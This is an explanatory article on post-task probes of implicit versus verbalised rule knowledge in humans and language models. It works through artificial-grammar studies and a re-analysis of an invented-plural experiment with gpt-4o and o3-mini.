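# Can a language model state the rule it just applied? Post-task probes of implicit and verbalised knowledge

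## Applying a rule and being able to state it

Native speakers of English can tell at once that "John has a cup of coffee" is grammatical and that "John a has cup of and coffee" is not, but most could not say which rules of word order the second string breaks. Rebuschat (2009), in *Implicit Learning of Natural Language Syntax*, uses a longer version of this pair as an everyday example of how people plan and understand complicated sentences in less than a second while knowing very little about how the underlying system works.

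Large language models can show the same kind of gap. A model may learn an invented plural ending from a few examples and apply it correctly to new nouns, but then describe the rule incorrectly. It may also state the rule correctly and fail to follow it.

*Implicit rule use* is behaviour on new cases that follows a rule, whether or not the system can state the rule. *Verbalised knowledge* is a rule that the system states in words when asked. A *post-task probe* is a question asked after the task about how the system chose its answers or what pattern the task contained. None of these terms implies anything about consciousness. The psychologists who developed the method wanted to know whether learning can be unconscious, but the problem they faced arises with any learner that performs well and explains badly, and most of their findings about asking questions also apply to machines.

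### Letter strings with a hidden grammar

The human version of the probe developed in experiments on implicit learning, a term Arthur Reber introduced in 1967. He wanted a laboratory analogue of language learning, according to *Implicit Learning*, a history of the field by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues. He used meaningless strings of letters generated by a finite-state grammar, which is a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. To make a string, one enters at the start, follows any arrow that leads onward, writes down its letter, and repeats this until reaching an exit. A small diagram of this sort can produce MVT, VXM and MTTV, but it excludes many other strings of the same letters.

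*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes an experiment by Reber in which participants memorised either strings from a grammar or random strings. Those who had studied the grammatical strings then judged whether new strings fitted the rules. They got 79% of the 44 test strings right, well above chance, but could not report the rules. Reber concluded that these participants had learned the grammar through an unconscious mechanism and stored it where they could not access it for verbal report.

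The basic finding is easy to reproduce. In *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2019), 30 people, 15 for each of two finite-state grammars, sorted 480 strings into correct and incorrect, with feedback after every answer. Their accuracy rose above chance on both grammars. The experimenters then gave them multiple-choice questions about the rules and asked them to write down any part of the rules they could. None of the 30 reported any of the rules.

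### Reasons that are plausible and wrong

A learner who gives no answer is easy to score. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected cases in which people answered readily but were wrong about the cause of their own behaviour. In the best known, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when giving a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

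In another of the studies, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, some of which were planted to prompt a later answer. For instance, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The eight planted pairs doubled the rate of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%, but almost none of the students gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. The shoppers may never have noticed the arrangement, but the students' answers are harder to explain that way, because nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect. However, these reports matched the real effects poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and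 for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the pair could have influenced.

Leading questions therefore do not solve this problem. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment that shows why. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he brushed past one cord and set it swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Maier also showed some participants a weight twirling on a cord, a cue he knew to be useless. Everyone who saw the useless cue before the real one credited the useless cue and denied that the other had helped.

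Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a cause consult their general beliefs about what causes what and report a cause that fits, rather than looking up the real one. Such a report will be right whenever the true cause is plausible. In a further study, students read a passage from a novel, and some received a version without one graphic paragraph. The paragraph made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shortened version predicted almost the same effect. The readers' explanations therefore contained little that an outsider could not have supplied, and the same may be true of a model's correct account of its own behaviour.

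*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), an early reply to the work in a journal of social theory, criticises its review of earlier research as selective and argues that its new data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell participants which answer would be suitable. A shopper who has just called one pair of stockings the best has an obvious motive not to say that it was chosen because it was on the right. Nisbett and Wilson said that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their predictions about what would influence people had mostly failed. The studies establish that people give confident, sensible and false explanations under ordinary conditions, but they do not estimate how common such explanations are.

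### When a bad report means missing knowledge

The weak point of the method is inferring from a poor report that someone has no reportable knowledge. Shanks and St. John set two conditions on this inference. Their *information criterion* requires the experimenter to ask about the information that actually changed the behaviour. If people improved by learning something other than the official rule, asking about that rule won't reveal what they learned, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that they know nothing they can report. The *sensitivity criterion* requires the test of awareness to be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. In practice, this means the test must be at least as good as the behavioural task at eliciting that knowledge.

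They show how an impressive study by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues fails both. People pressed a button to say which quarter of a screen a target had appeared in. Trials came in sevens, and the target's places on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together fixed its place on trial 7. Over thousands of sequences people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. None could report a rule. But the experimenters counted people as aware only if they could give a complete sequence of four earlier places plus the final one, and nobody needed to know that much to speed up. If the target was in one particular quarter on trial 6, it was twice as likely to appear in two of the quarters on trial 7 as in the other two. Someone who had noticed only this would have responded faster and still been counted as unaware. The request for a report was also an insensitive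 test, because it took away the screen, the keyboard and the rhythm of the trials, which had all prompted people during the task.

Knowledge of letter pairs, rather than of the grammar, could explain how people judge Reber's letter strings. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested this explanation in three experiments with 264 students. In the first, some students studied 20 whole strings for ten minutes, while others spent the same time on a list of 51 letter pairs taken from those strings, with each pair in the same proportion as in the strings. The students given the list saw no whole strings before the test, so they could not learn how a string is ordered from beginning to end. Their judgments of new strings did not differ from those of the other students.

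In the second experiment, an ungrammatical string either contained a pair that the grammar never produces or contained only legitimate pairs, some in the wrong places. Perruchet and Pacteau scored the judgments as the percentage of ungrammatical strings that students rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings that they rejected, so random answers give zero. Students scored 22 on strings with illegitimate pairs and only 7 on strings with misplaced legitimate pairs. In the third experiment, students rated how familiar pairs looked. Of 25 pairs from the training strings, they rated only 3 as less familiar than any new pair, and their ratings rose with how often a pair had occurred (a correlation of 0.61).

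On this evidence, Reber's participants probably did have knowledge they could report, but he asked them for something else. Letter pairs do not account for everything people learned. They also knew which pairs could start or end a string, and Shanks and St. John concede that some learning goes beyond letters. In one study, people who had looked at letter strings were about five percentage points better at judging sequences of musical tones from the same grammar, where knowing letter pairs could not help them. The effect is small, and Shanks and St. John suspect that people could have reported whatever simple regularity lay behind it if asked.

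An open question such as "what were the rules?" is also a hard memory test. It offers no cues, and people may think it asks for proper rules and leave out the fragments they know. Recognition tests detect knowledge that free recall misses, and the reverse rarely happens. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, an article from the same dispute, points out that researchers who believed in inaccessible knowledge tended to use recall-like reports, while their critics used recognition. One remedy is to make the question more like the task, for example by showing the beginning of a string and asking which letters could come next. Reber's side replied that a person might choose the right letter using the same unconscious knowledge that guides the judgments, in which case the test measures the wrong thing. Nobody in this literature found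 a test close enough to the task to capture what people know but different enough to avoid simply repeating it.

Asking earlier doesn't help either. Shanks and St. John cite an experiment in which people learned which pictures went together. When they also had to report their expectations during learning, the share of pairings they seemed to be aware of afterwards rose from 18% to 77%. Being asked had led them to look for the pairings, and this effect is the main reason for putting a probe after the task.

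### Asking for the basis of each judgment

Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, changed the question. They did not ask people to produce a rule at the end. After every single judgment they asked what it had rested on. *Guess* meant that the person might as well have flipped a coin. *Intuition* meant some confidence and no idea why. *Memory* meant recollection of particular strings or parts of strings, and *rules* meant a rule from the training phase that the person could state if asked. (A further option, knowledge from before the experiment, went almost unused.)

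The options are based on a distinction between structural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the training strings are built, and judgment knowledge, which is knowledge that a particular string is built the same way. The native speaker with the scrambled sentence is certain of her judgment but unaware of the structure behind it, so she would tick "intuition". A researcher using only confidence ratings would class her knowledge as conscious, although only her judgment knowledge is.

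In Dienes and Scott's first experiment, 25 volunteers judged 64% of strings correctly and attributed 81% of their judgments to guessing or intuition. Those judgments were right about 65% of the time, against 76% for judgments they attributed to memory or rules. To check whether these labels reflected a real difference, Dienes and Scott tested whether changes in training affected them. In a second experiment, with 80 people, half called out random numbers while they studied the strings. Overall accuracy did not change reliably, but the share of judgments attributed to memory or rules fell from 49% to 40%, as one would expect if conscious rule-finding needs attention. This is fair evidence that the labels reflect a real difference, but choosing "rules" records only a person's belief that she could state a rule.

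Rebuschat and Williams (2012), in *Implicit and explicit knowledge in second language acquisition*, collected both the ticks and the statements. They taught English speakers a hybrid language with English words in German order, as in "Yesterday scribbled David a long letter to his family". The verb comes second in an ordinary main clause, last in a subordinate clause, and first in a main clause that follows a subordinate one. The learners were never told to look for rules; they judged whether each sentence made sense. In a first experiment this produced no reliable learning overall. In the second, the learners also repeated each sentence aloud, and they then classified 61.6% of 60 new sentences correctly, against 42.9% for people without training. They also gave the basis of each decision:

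| Stated basis | Share of judgments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10% | 56% |
| Intuition | 32% | 59% |
| Memory | 15% | 57% |
| Rule | 43% | 65% |

Only the figures for intuition and rule were reliably above chance. "Rule" was the most frequent and most accurate answer, yet nobody stated a rule that matched the language when given a questionnaire about the rules. Several people wrote that a verb could come at the end of a sentence but left out that this holds only for subordinate clauses. Their statement is wrong about the hybrid language but describes what the group had learned fairly well, since the trained learners accepted 79% of simple sentences with the verb wrongly at the end, compared with 49% among the untrained. A grader using the official grammar would mark the statement as a failure, even though it may well have been an accurate report of a cruder rule.

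In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars of Various Complexity*, Lavrova and Scolari (2025) had 64 students retype 50 strings from an "alien language" and then judge 50 new ones. The students were right 54% of the time, just above chance, and none could describe a meaningful pattern. By Reber's standard this is implicit knowledge. But when the students had little confidence in an answer, they did no better than chance, so the study found no sign of knowledge that they had without knowing it. Learners who score 54% have picked up very little, so a probe's failure to elicit a rule from them may mean little.

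### The same question put to a language model

Alamia and colleagues also trained small neural networks on their grammars, using about as many strings as the people had received, and the networks learned the grammars too. These networks could not state a rule, because each had a single output unit that classed a string as correct or incorrect. A language model does the task and answers questions about it, both in text.

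A language model can acquire a rule in two ways. In *in-context learning*, it learns from examples in its prompt (the text it receives as input), and its weights (the internal numbers set by training) do not change. For example, a model shown ten invented nouns with their plurals may correctly form the plural of an eleventh, but it loses this ability in a new conversation without the examples. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights, so the model can apply the rule in a new conversation without any examples.

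A *reasoning model* is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Such a model may state a rule before it forms its first plural, so the answer to a later probe may already be in its written reasoning. A model without this step produces the plural straight away, and any statement of the rule comes afterwards.

The main difference from the human experiments is that, in in-context learning, the examples are usually still in the prompt when the question comes, often along with the model's own answers. Reber's participants had given back their strings and had only their memory to work from. The model can reread its examples and work out the rule afresh, whatever it did during the task. Shanks and St. John described a weaker version of this problem in people, who might become aware of a relationship only at the test, by watching their own reactions to the test, a possibility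 they called difficult to exclude.

Keeping the examples in the prompt changes how much each possible result shows. The model still has every cue it had during the task, so the objection about uncued recall mostly no longer applies, and a model that applies a rule but cannot state it has failed under easier conditions than Reber's participants faced. The information criterion still applies, since the model may have followed a cruder pattern than the one the experimenter had in mind. A correct statement is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answers than it looks, because the model could produce it from the examples alone. Fine-tuning is closer to the human case, because the training examples are no longer in the prompt and the model has to answer from what its weights have retained.

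## One experiment from start to finish: a made-up plural ending

In the first of three experiments in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models examples of an invented plural ending, had them form the plurals of new nouns, and then asked the models how they had decided. The experiment is small, and readers can check much of it by hand because the paper includes the prompts and example paragraphs.

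The task is based on the wug test, which Jean Berko devised in 1958. She showed children an invented creature called a wug, then two of them, and had the children finish the sentence "There are two ___". A child who answers "wugs" has never heard the word before, so she must have some way of forming new plurals.

### Nine nouns and a rule with exceptions

*Testing the Tolerance Principle* (Schuler, Yang and Newport, 2016) used an artificial language to find out how many exceptions a learner will accept before giving up on a rule. According to Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, a speaker whose rule has exceptions must check each word against the list of exceptions before applying the rule. If the list grows too long, storing every word with its own form is quicker than using a rule. Yang puts the limit at N/ln N exceptions, where N is the number of words the rule could apply to. In a large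 sample of speech to children, he counted 1,022 English past-tense verbs, which gives a limit of 147. Only 127 of them were irregular, so the principle correctly predicts that children learning English will learn to add "-ed".

For nine nouns the limit is 9/2.197, or 4.096. Schuler and colleagues therefore made two versions of a nine-noun language with the regular plural ending -ka. One has five regular nouns and four exceptions, just inside the limit, and the other has three regular nouns and six exceptions. Each exception has an ending of its own. These are the nouns as Ma and Xu used them:

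| Noun | Times in the plural | Ending with 4 exceptions | Ending with 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| mawg | 16 | -ka | -ka |
| tomber | 8 | -ka | -ka |
| glim | 5 | -ka | -ka |
| zup | 4 | -ka | -po |
| spad | 4 | -ka | -lee |
| daygin | 3 | -po | -bae |
| flairb | 3 | -lee | -tay |
| klidam | 3 | -bae | -muy |
| lepal | 3 | -tay | -woo |

The regular nouns are the most frequent ones in both versions. With four exceptions, -ka appears on 16 + 8 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 37 of the 49 plurals a learner meets, or 75.5%. With six exceptions, only a third of the nouns take -ka, but it still appears on 16 + 8 + 5 = 29 of the 49 plurals, or 59.2%. In that second version, a learner who counts nouns should stop extending -ka to new words, while a learner who counts occurrences should keep doing so.

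Schuler and colleagues counted 48 plurals, not 49, with shares of 75% and 58.3%. Ma and Xu's paragraphs contain the same 48 plurals and one error, where a character brings "a green glim" with the plural ending -ka attached. The extra -ka hardly changes the shares, but it is a counterexample to the rule that singular nouns have no ending.

### From pictures to paragraphs

In the original experiment, 20 adults and 15 children aged five to eight went through 72 sentences in random order. Each began with the invented verb "gentif", meaning "there is" or "there are", and came with a picture of one, two, four or six objects. The learners repeated each sentence aloud or typed it. They then saw six new nouns in the singular and had to supply the plural for three or five objects, twice for each noun.

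Ma and Xu turned this into text. They first described a game with words from an artificial language and told the model that some questions about the game would come at the end. They then gave it 13 short English paragraphs in random order, each about one of the nine nouns. In one, Sally has five klidambae, gives two klidambae each to Anne and Susanne, and keeps one klidam. The numbers and the English grammar show which nouns are plural.

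In the test, the model read a dialogue about someone's lost sep, norg, geed, daffin, fluggit or bleggin and filled in a blank that came after a number. It had to reply with only the missing word. Two final questions followed: "How did you decide the word for the blank in the testing round?" and "Can you tell me more about the patterns you observed?"

Ma and Xu tested gpt-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, which they set to low reasoning effort. They ran each model 15 times per condition, five times for each of three random paragraph orders. For gpt-4o, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeated runs of the same prompt produce almost the same output.

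### How often each group used -ka

The *regularisation rate* is the share of new items to which a learner applies the regular marker, the word or ending that carries the pattern. Here the marker is -ka. The human figures come from the original study.

| | 5 regular, 4 exceptions | 3 regular, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of -ka in the examples | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Human adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
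| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Human children | 91.7% | 16.9% |

The children did what the Tolerance Principle predicts. In the condition with four exceptions, six out of seven children put -ka on every new noun, but only one out of eight did in the condition with six. The others in that group mostly left the noun bare. Adults used -ka about as often as they had encountered it, which psychologists call probability matching, and their rates in the two conditions did not differ reliably.

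The averages for o3-mini are very close to the shares in the examples, and Ma and Xu conclude that it matches probabilities as adults do. The individual runs make this less certain. In the first condition, a run that matched the examples would use -ka in about nine of its twelve answers. Instead, some runs used -ka nearly everywhere and others hardly at all, and a mixture of the two can produce the same average. The human adults were divided in a similar way. The prompts suggest that each run of the model was one continuous conversation. If so, the split in its runs could also arise because a model that has answered "sepka" and "norgka" has those answers in its context when it reaches "geed", and may simply continue the series.

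Ma and Xu found no significant difference between o3-mini's two conditions (p = 0.25), though the rate fell by 18.9 points. With 15 runs per condition, this is weak evidence that the number of exceptions made no difference.

For gpt-4o the fall was 36.7 points and highly significant. Ma and Xu suggest that this model, like children, responds to how many nouns take the ending rather than how often the ending occurs. The fall is in the same direction as the children's, but no gpt-4o run used -ka on every noun in either condition. Two conditions also cannot distinguish a threshold at 4.096 exceptions from a gradual decline as exceptions accumulate. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, trained many small language models from scratch on an invented word-order rule and varied the share of exceptions much more finely. In six series of models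 that had learned something, they found no significant jump in accuracy at Yang's limit. Those models learned by changing their weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about learning from a prompt, but it is a reason not to read gpt-4o's fall as evidence of a child-like threshold.

### What the models answered when asked

Ma and Xu gave each run's closing answers two yes-or-no scores. The *recognition code* is yes if the answers acknowledge that a regular pattern exists, and the *naming code* is yes if they correctly identify -ka as the regular marker. The table gives the number of runs out of 15 that scored yes on each code.

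| | Recognised a pattern | Named -ka |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, 4 exceptions | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-4o, 6 exceptions | 2 | 0 |
| o3-mini, 4 exceptions | 10 | 10 |
| o3-mini, 6 exceptions | 9 | 7 |

The first row shows the gap between implicit rule use and verbalised knowledge in its simplest form. With four exceptions, gpt-4o put -ka on 41.7% of the new nouns, but it did not correctly identify -ka as the regular ending in any of its 15 runs, even though it was asked directly about patterns.

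Some of the runs behind those zeros showed partial knowledge. Ma and Xu mention that some gpt-4o runs called both -ka and -po regular. This answer includes the right marker but scores zero because it adds a wrong one. A more lenient coder would give gpt-4o a few points, which would shrink the contrast with o3-mini.

The condition with six exceptions has a second difficulty. If a model answers that each noun has its own ending and that there is no general rule, the recognition code marks the answer as a failure. Yet six of the nine nouns fit that description, and by the Tolerance Principle a learner ought to conclude the same. This may partly explain the low counts in the bottom half of each model's results.

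Schuler and colleagues gave their learners a rating test on the nouns and endings they had heard, but they do not describe asking anyone to state the rule. Ma and Xu can therefore compare how the models and people use -ka, but not how well they can explain it.

Ma and Xu also checked whether runs that explained the pattern better used -ka more. They found this in two cases. The regularisation rate correlated with the naming code for o3-mini with six exceptions (r = 0.66, p < 0.01) and with the recognition code for gpt-4o with four exceptions (r = 0.53, p < 0.05). They attribute the lack of a significant correlation for o3-mini with four exceptions to a ceiling effect, since most runs used -ka heavily, and for gpt-4o with six exceptions to a floor effect, since most runs never used it. No correlation can be calculated for gpt-4o's naming code, because every run scored zero.

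Fifteen runs are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.22 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.66, and from about 0.02 to 0.82 for the correlation of 0.53. Ma and Xu mention four correlations, and a common correction for four tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The o3-mini result (p about 0.007) is still significant at that threshold, but the gpt-4o result (p about 0.04) is not.

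Even the firmer correlation does not show where the closing answers came from. It would be the same whether a run of o3-mini settled on -ka in its reasoning before filling the first blank or inferred the pattern from its own twelve answers when asked.

### Testing the difference between the models

In the first condition, o3-mini recognised a pattern in 10 runs and gpt-4o in 6. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for counts this small, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the 16 runs that recognised a pattern were scattered at random among the two models' 30 runs, o3-mini would have at least 10 of them 13.6% of the time. Counting equally uneven splits in gpt-4o's favour doubles this to a two-sided p-value of about 0.27, so the two models may not differ in how often they recognise a pattern.

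Naming gives a different result. All ten runs that named -ka were o3-mini's. There are 30,045,015 ways to pick 10 runs out of 30, and only 3,003 of them take all ten from o3-mini's 15. That is about one in 10,000, and doubling it gives a p-value of about 0.0002. With six exceptions, the same test gives about 0.02 for recognition (9 against 2) and 0.006 for naming (7 against 0).

Lenient coding would weaken the naming result but might not overturn it. If three of gpt-4o's runs in the first condition had received credit for mentioning -ka alongside -po, the comparison would be 10 against 3, with p about 0.03. With four such runs, p would be about 0.07.

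The larger problem is that Fisher's test treats the 30 runs as independent, and they are not. Five runs of gpt-4o with the same paragraphs in the same order at temperature zero are close to five copies of one run. A standard formula gives the number of independent runs that a clustered sample is worth:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n = 15 is the total number of runs, m = 5 is the number of runs that share an order, and ρ is the correlation between runs within an order. The effective sample size is 15 if ρ is 0, 5 if ρ is 0.5, and 3 if ρ is 1.

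ρ was below 1, because if all five runs with the same order had always agreed, every count would be 0, 5, 10 or 15, and gpt-4o's recognition counts were 6 and 2. Small numerical differences in how a provider runs a model can change an answer even at temperature zero. The totals aren't enough to tell how far below 1 ρ was, and this affects whether the results are significant. If each model's 15 runs were equivalent to three independent ones, no result could reach significance, since even 3 out of 3 against 0 out of 3 has a two-sided p of 0.10. If they were equivalent to five, o3-mini's 10 out of 15 would become roughly 3 out of 5, and 3 out of 5 against 0 out of 5 gives a p of about 0.17.

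Counting paragraph orders instead of runs gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate for the naming code. Each order contributed only five runs, so o3-mini's 10 successes in the first condition must come from at least two orders, and so must its 7 in the second. Across both conditions, at least four of its six sets of runs contained a correct naming, against none of six for gpt-4o. Fisher's test on 4 against 0 gives p = 0.06. This suggests that the difference in naming is probably real, though the evidence is far weaker than p = 0.0002 implies.

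Using fifteen different paragraph orders, with one run each, would have made the runs far more independent without requiring more of them. Changing the nouns and endings between runs would have helped even more, because every run used the same nine nouns and the same regular ending, and "-ka" may be easier or harder for a model to pick out than another syllable.

### What to compare 41.7% with

The claim that gpt-4o used a rule it could not state depends on 41.7% being a sign of rule use. There is no obvious baseline for a model that has learned nothing, and the plausible ones differ widely.

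| How a learner might choose an ending | Expected -ka, 4 exceptions | Expected -ka, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the noun bare, or adds English -s | 0% | 0% |
| Picks at random among the endings it has seen | 20% | 14% |
| Copies the ending of a randomly chosen noun | 56% | 33% |
| Copies the ending of a randomly chosen plural in the text | 76% | 59% |
| Always applies the regular ending | 100% | 100% |

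The second row follows the baseline in *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models have to work out hidden rules in text-based adventure games. The baseline picks uniformly at random from the distinct answers in the examples. The examples contain five different endings in the first condition and seven in the second, so this baseline would write -ka one time in five and one time in seven, respectively.

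By that standard, gpt-4o's 41.7% is about twice what guessing would produce, but less than a learner would score by copying the ending of a randomly chosen noun, without knowing that one ending was regular. The score is equally consistent with a model that half-learned the rule and one that sometimes copied an ending and sometimes added no ending.

The 5.0% in the other condition is below every baseline except the first. The percentages are consistent with twelve answers per run, as in the human study. That would make 180 answers per condition, of which only about 9 used -ka. A model choosing endings at random would have used it about 26 times. In that condition gpt-4o was evidently doing something else, but the regularisation rate cannot show what. More is known about the children, because Schuler and colleagues reported that most of their answers had no ending at all.

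The model may also have used *exemplar matching*, which means answering by similarity to remembered examples and not by a general rule. Two of the new nouns, "daffin" and "bleggin", end like "daygin", which takes -po in the first condition. A model that went by sound might write "daffinpo" and "blegginpo" and give -ka to nouns that sounded like "mawg" or "spad". When asked about patterns, it might then say that -ka and -po were both regular. Ma and Xu coded that answer as a mistake, but it would accurately describe what the model had done. This is conjecture, and rates broken down by noun would show whether it is right.

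The same table qualifies the result for o3-mini, whose rates of 75.6% and 56.7% are almost exactly what copying from a random plural would yield. The evidence for a rule is that the model used -ka throughout some runs, which random copying would almost never produce, and could name the ending in many of those runs.

### Newer models

OpenAI has since replaced both models. Its *Deprecations* list set October 23, 2026 as the date developers would lose access to o3-mini, so no one can exactly repeat that half of the experiment. OpenAI has set January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for the remaining versions of gpt-4o and recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement.

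No one seems to have published a replication of the plural experiment on a model from 2026. A replication would take few resources, and the codes for gpt-4o and o3-mini may not carry over to current models. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a wug test in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, in which models inflected invented words about as accurately as people did. But plurals in those languages are very common in training data, so the result doesn't show how well models pick up a new ending from 13 paragraphs.

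Zheng and colleagues ran the closest test of the gap itself on 2026 models. In a typical task, a model reads accounts of earlier adventurers and must work out which weapon defeats a guardian of a given class and role. The researchers measured how efficiently each of six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, succeeded in the game. Separately, they showed each model the same kind of accounts, asked it to describe the hidden rule, and scored the description from 0 to 2. The two measures correlated at 0.54 across 48 model-task combinations, compared with 0.85 for the seven people who tried a subset of the tasks.

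Several combinations scored near zero on stating the rule but still had a fair amount of success in the game, more than people who described the rule equally badly. This gap was clearest for a Gemini model. Zheng and colleagues attribute it at least partly to copying, because success on one task tracked the chance that the right answer was already among the examples, not how much the examples revealed about the rule. The gap between performing a task and stating its rule therefore persists in 2026 models on rules harder than a plural ending, but it is still unclear whether the models use a rule to perform the task.

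## Showing that the model applies the rule and not a shortcut

A model's failure to state a rule is informative only if the model used the rule, so a probe must first establish this from the model's behaviour. In Lavrova and Scolari's study, for example, the students and gpt-4o performed too poorly to show that they had learned the rule. High accuracy isn't sufficient evidence either, because a model can match the rule's answers by comparing new cases with similar examples, repeating a common answer, or following a different rule that happens to fit.

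### Answering by resemblance

Exemplar matching gives the same answers as a rule when the most similar examples all follow the rule. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs test items for which they give different answers.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) built such a test from coloured shapes in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Suppose green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep". A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep", and then has to name a green circle. A learner who knows the colour rule will answer "dax", but so will one who goes by resemblance, because only the green diamond has anything in common with the green circle.

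The second version adds a purple circle, which is a fep. This makes no difference to a learner with the rule, but a learner who goes by resemblance no longer has a clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how far the learner relies on resemblance. It is 0 for a pure rule-follower and 0.5 for a learner who falls from 100% to 50%. In a plural task, new nouns that sound like the exceptions, such as "daffin" beside "daygin", can test for the same reliance.

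*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) looked for exemplar matching in how GPT-J, an older open model, turns invented adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness. The researchers trained two simple programs on word pairs from GPT-J's training text, one that learns rules and one that compares a new word with stored words. For adjectives in -able and -ish, where English is almost regular, the two programs made identical predictions, so they matched GPT-J equally well.

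The programs disagreed on less regular adjectives. For "pepulative", the rule program predicted -ity, the usual ending after -tive. The version of the exemplar program that counted every occurrence of a word predicted -ness, because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26. GPT-J also preferred -ness. Across the adjectives in -ous, this exemplar program predicted 70.3% of GPT-J's choices, compared with 65.7% for the better rule program. For adjectives in -ive, its lead was smaller and not reliable. The advantage is modest, but it could appear only where the pattern was irregular.

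GPT-J had this knowledge in its weights. Models may treat examples in a prompt differently, and model size seems to matter. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), a large language model generalised from its prompt partly by rule, while one with a billion parameters behaved almost exactly like an exemplar matcher. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another.

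### Copying a common answer

Models also tend to repeat the most common answer in the prompt. In *BiasICL* (2025), models made diagnoses from medical images after seeing labelled examples. They gave more positive diagnoses as the share of positive examples rose, with the total number of examples held constant.

A model's acceptance rate does not always rise in proportion to the number of acceptances among its worked examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) studied a small language model that graded answers to questions about videos. When one or two of its four examples were acceptances, the model accepted between 55% and 58% of the answers, close to the 56.5% that human graders accepted. When three were acceptances, it accepted 86%, though this was tested with only one set of examples.

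This tendency could explain o3-mini's use of -ka, because the regular nouns in Ma and Xu's paragraphs were also the most frequent. Giving the irregular endings to the four most frequent nouns would separate the two explanations. The ending -ka would still belong to five of the nine nouns but would appear on only 16 of the 49 plurals. A model that copied the ending of a random plural would use -ka 33% of the time, and one that copied the ending of a random noun would use it 56% of the time. A model that always applied the rule would use it 100% of the time.

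### A different rule that fits the same examples

In a grid puzzle described in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a grey figure serves as the template for a coloured shape. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed this and proposed deleting the most frequent colour. Grey happened to be the most frequent colour in every demonstration, so the wrong rule fitted them all. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) traces some of people's wrong answers on such puzzles to rules that likewise fit every demonstration and fail only on the test.

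Researchers can test for this by thinking of likely shortcuts in advance and including items on which the shortcuts and the rule give different answers. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) show how much such items can change a conclusion. They gave models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and asked about its grammar, for instance whether numerals come before nouns.

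The models had already learned most of the languages. From 16 sentence pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna could name 80% of the 195 languages, and the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 could name 66% and 59%. With up to 128 pairs, mismatching the sentences and their translations changed the open models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Yet the models quoted sentences from the mismatched pairs as often as from the correct ones, so a quotation is poor evidence of where an answer came from.

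To prevent recall, Zhang and colleagues replaced the letters of each language, including accented ones, because the set of accented or special letters can identify most of the languages in Latin script. The models could then name almost none of the languages, and correctly matched translations began to help. However, English grammar gives the right answer to 62% of the questions, so this improvement may not be evidence of induction.

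When the researchers replaced the English translations with ones in another language, the models' answers moved towards that language's grammar. With translations in Japanese, which puts verbs last, Gemma 4 wrongly said that 74% of the languages without this order had it, compared with 15% when it saw no translations. Only questions on which the tested language differed from the translation language could reveal this. An invented ending such as -ka avoids most of the recall problem, but a model may still use the English ending and write "seps".

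### Right answers without the right rule

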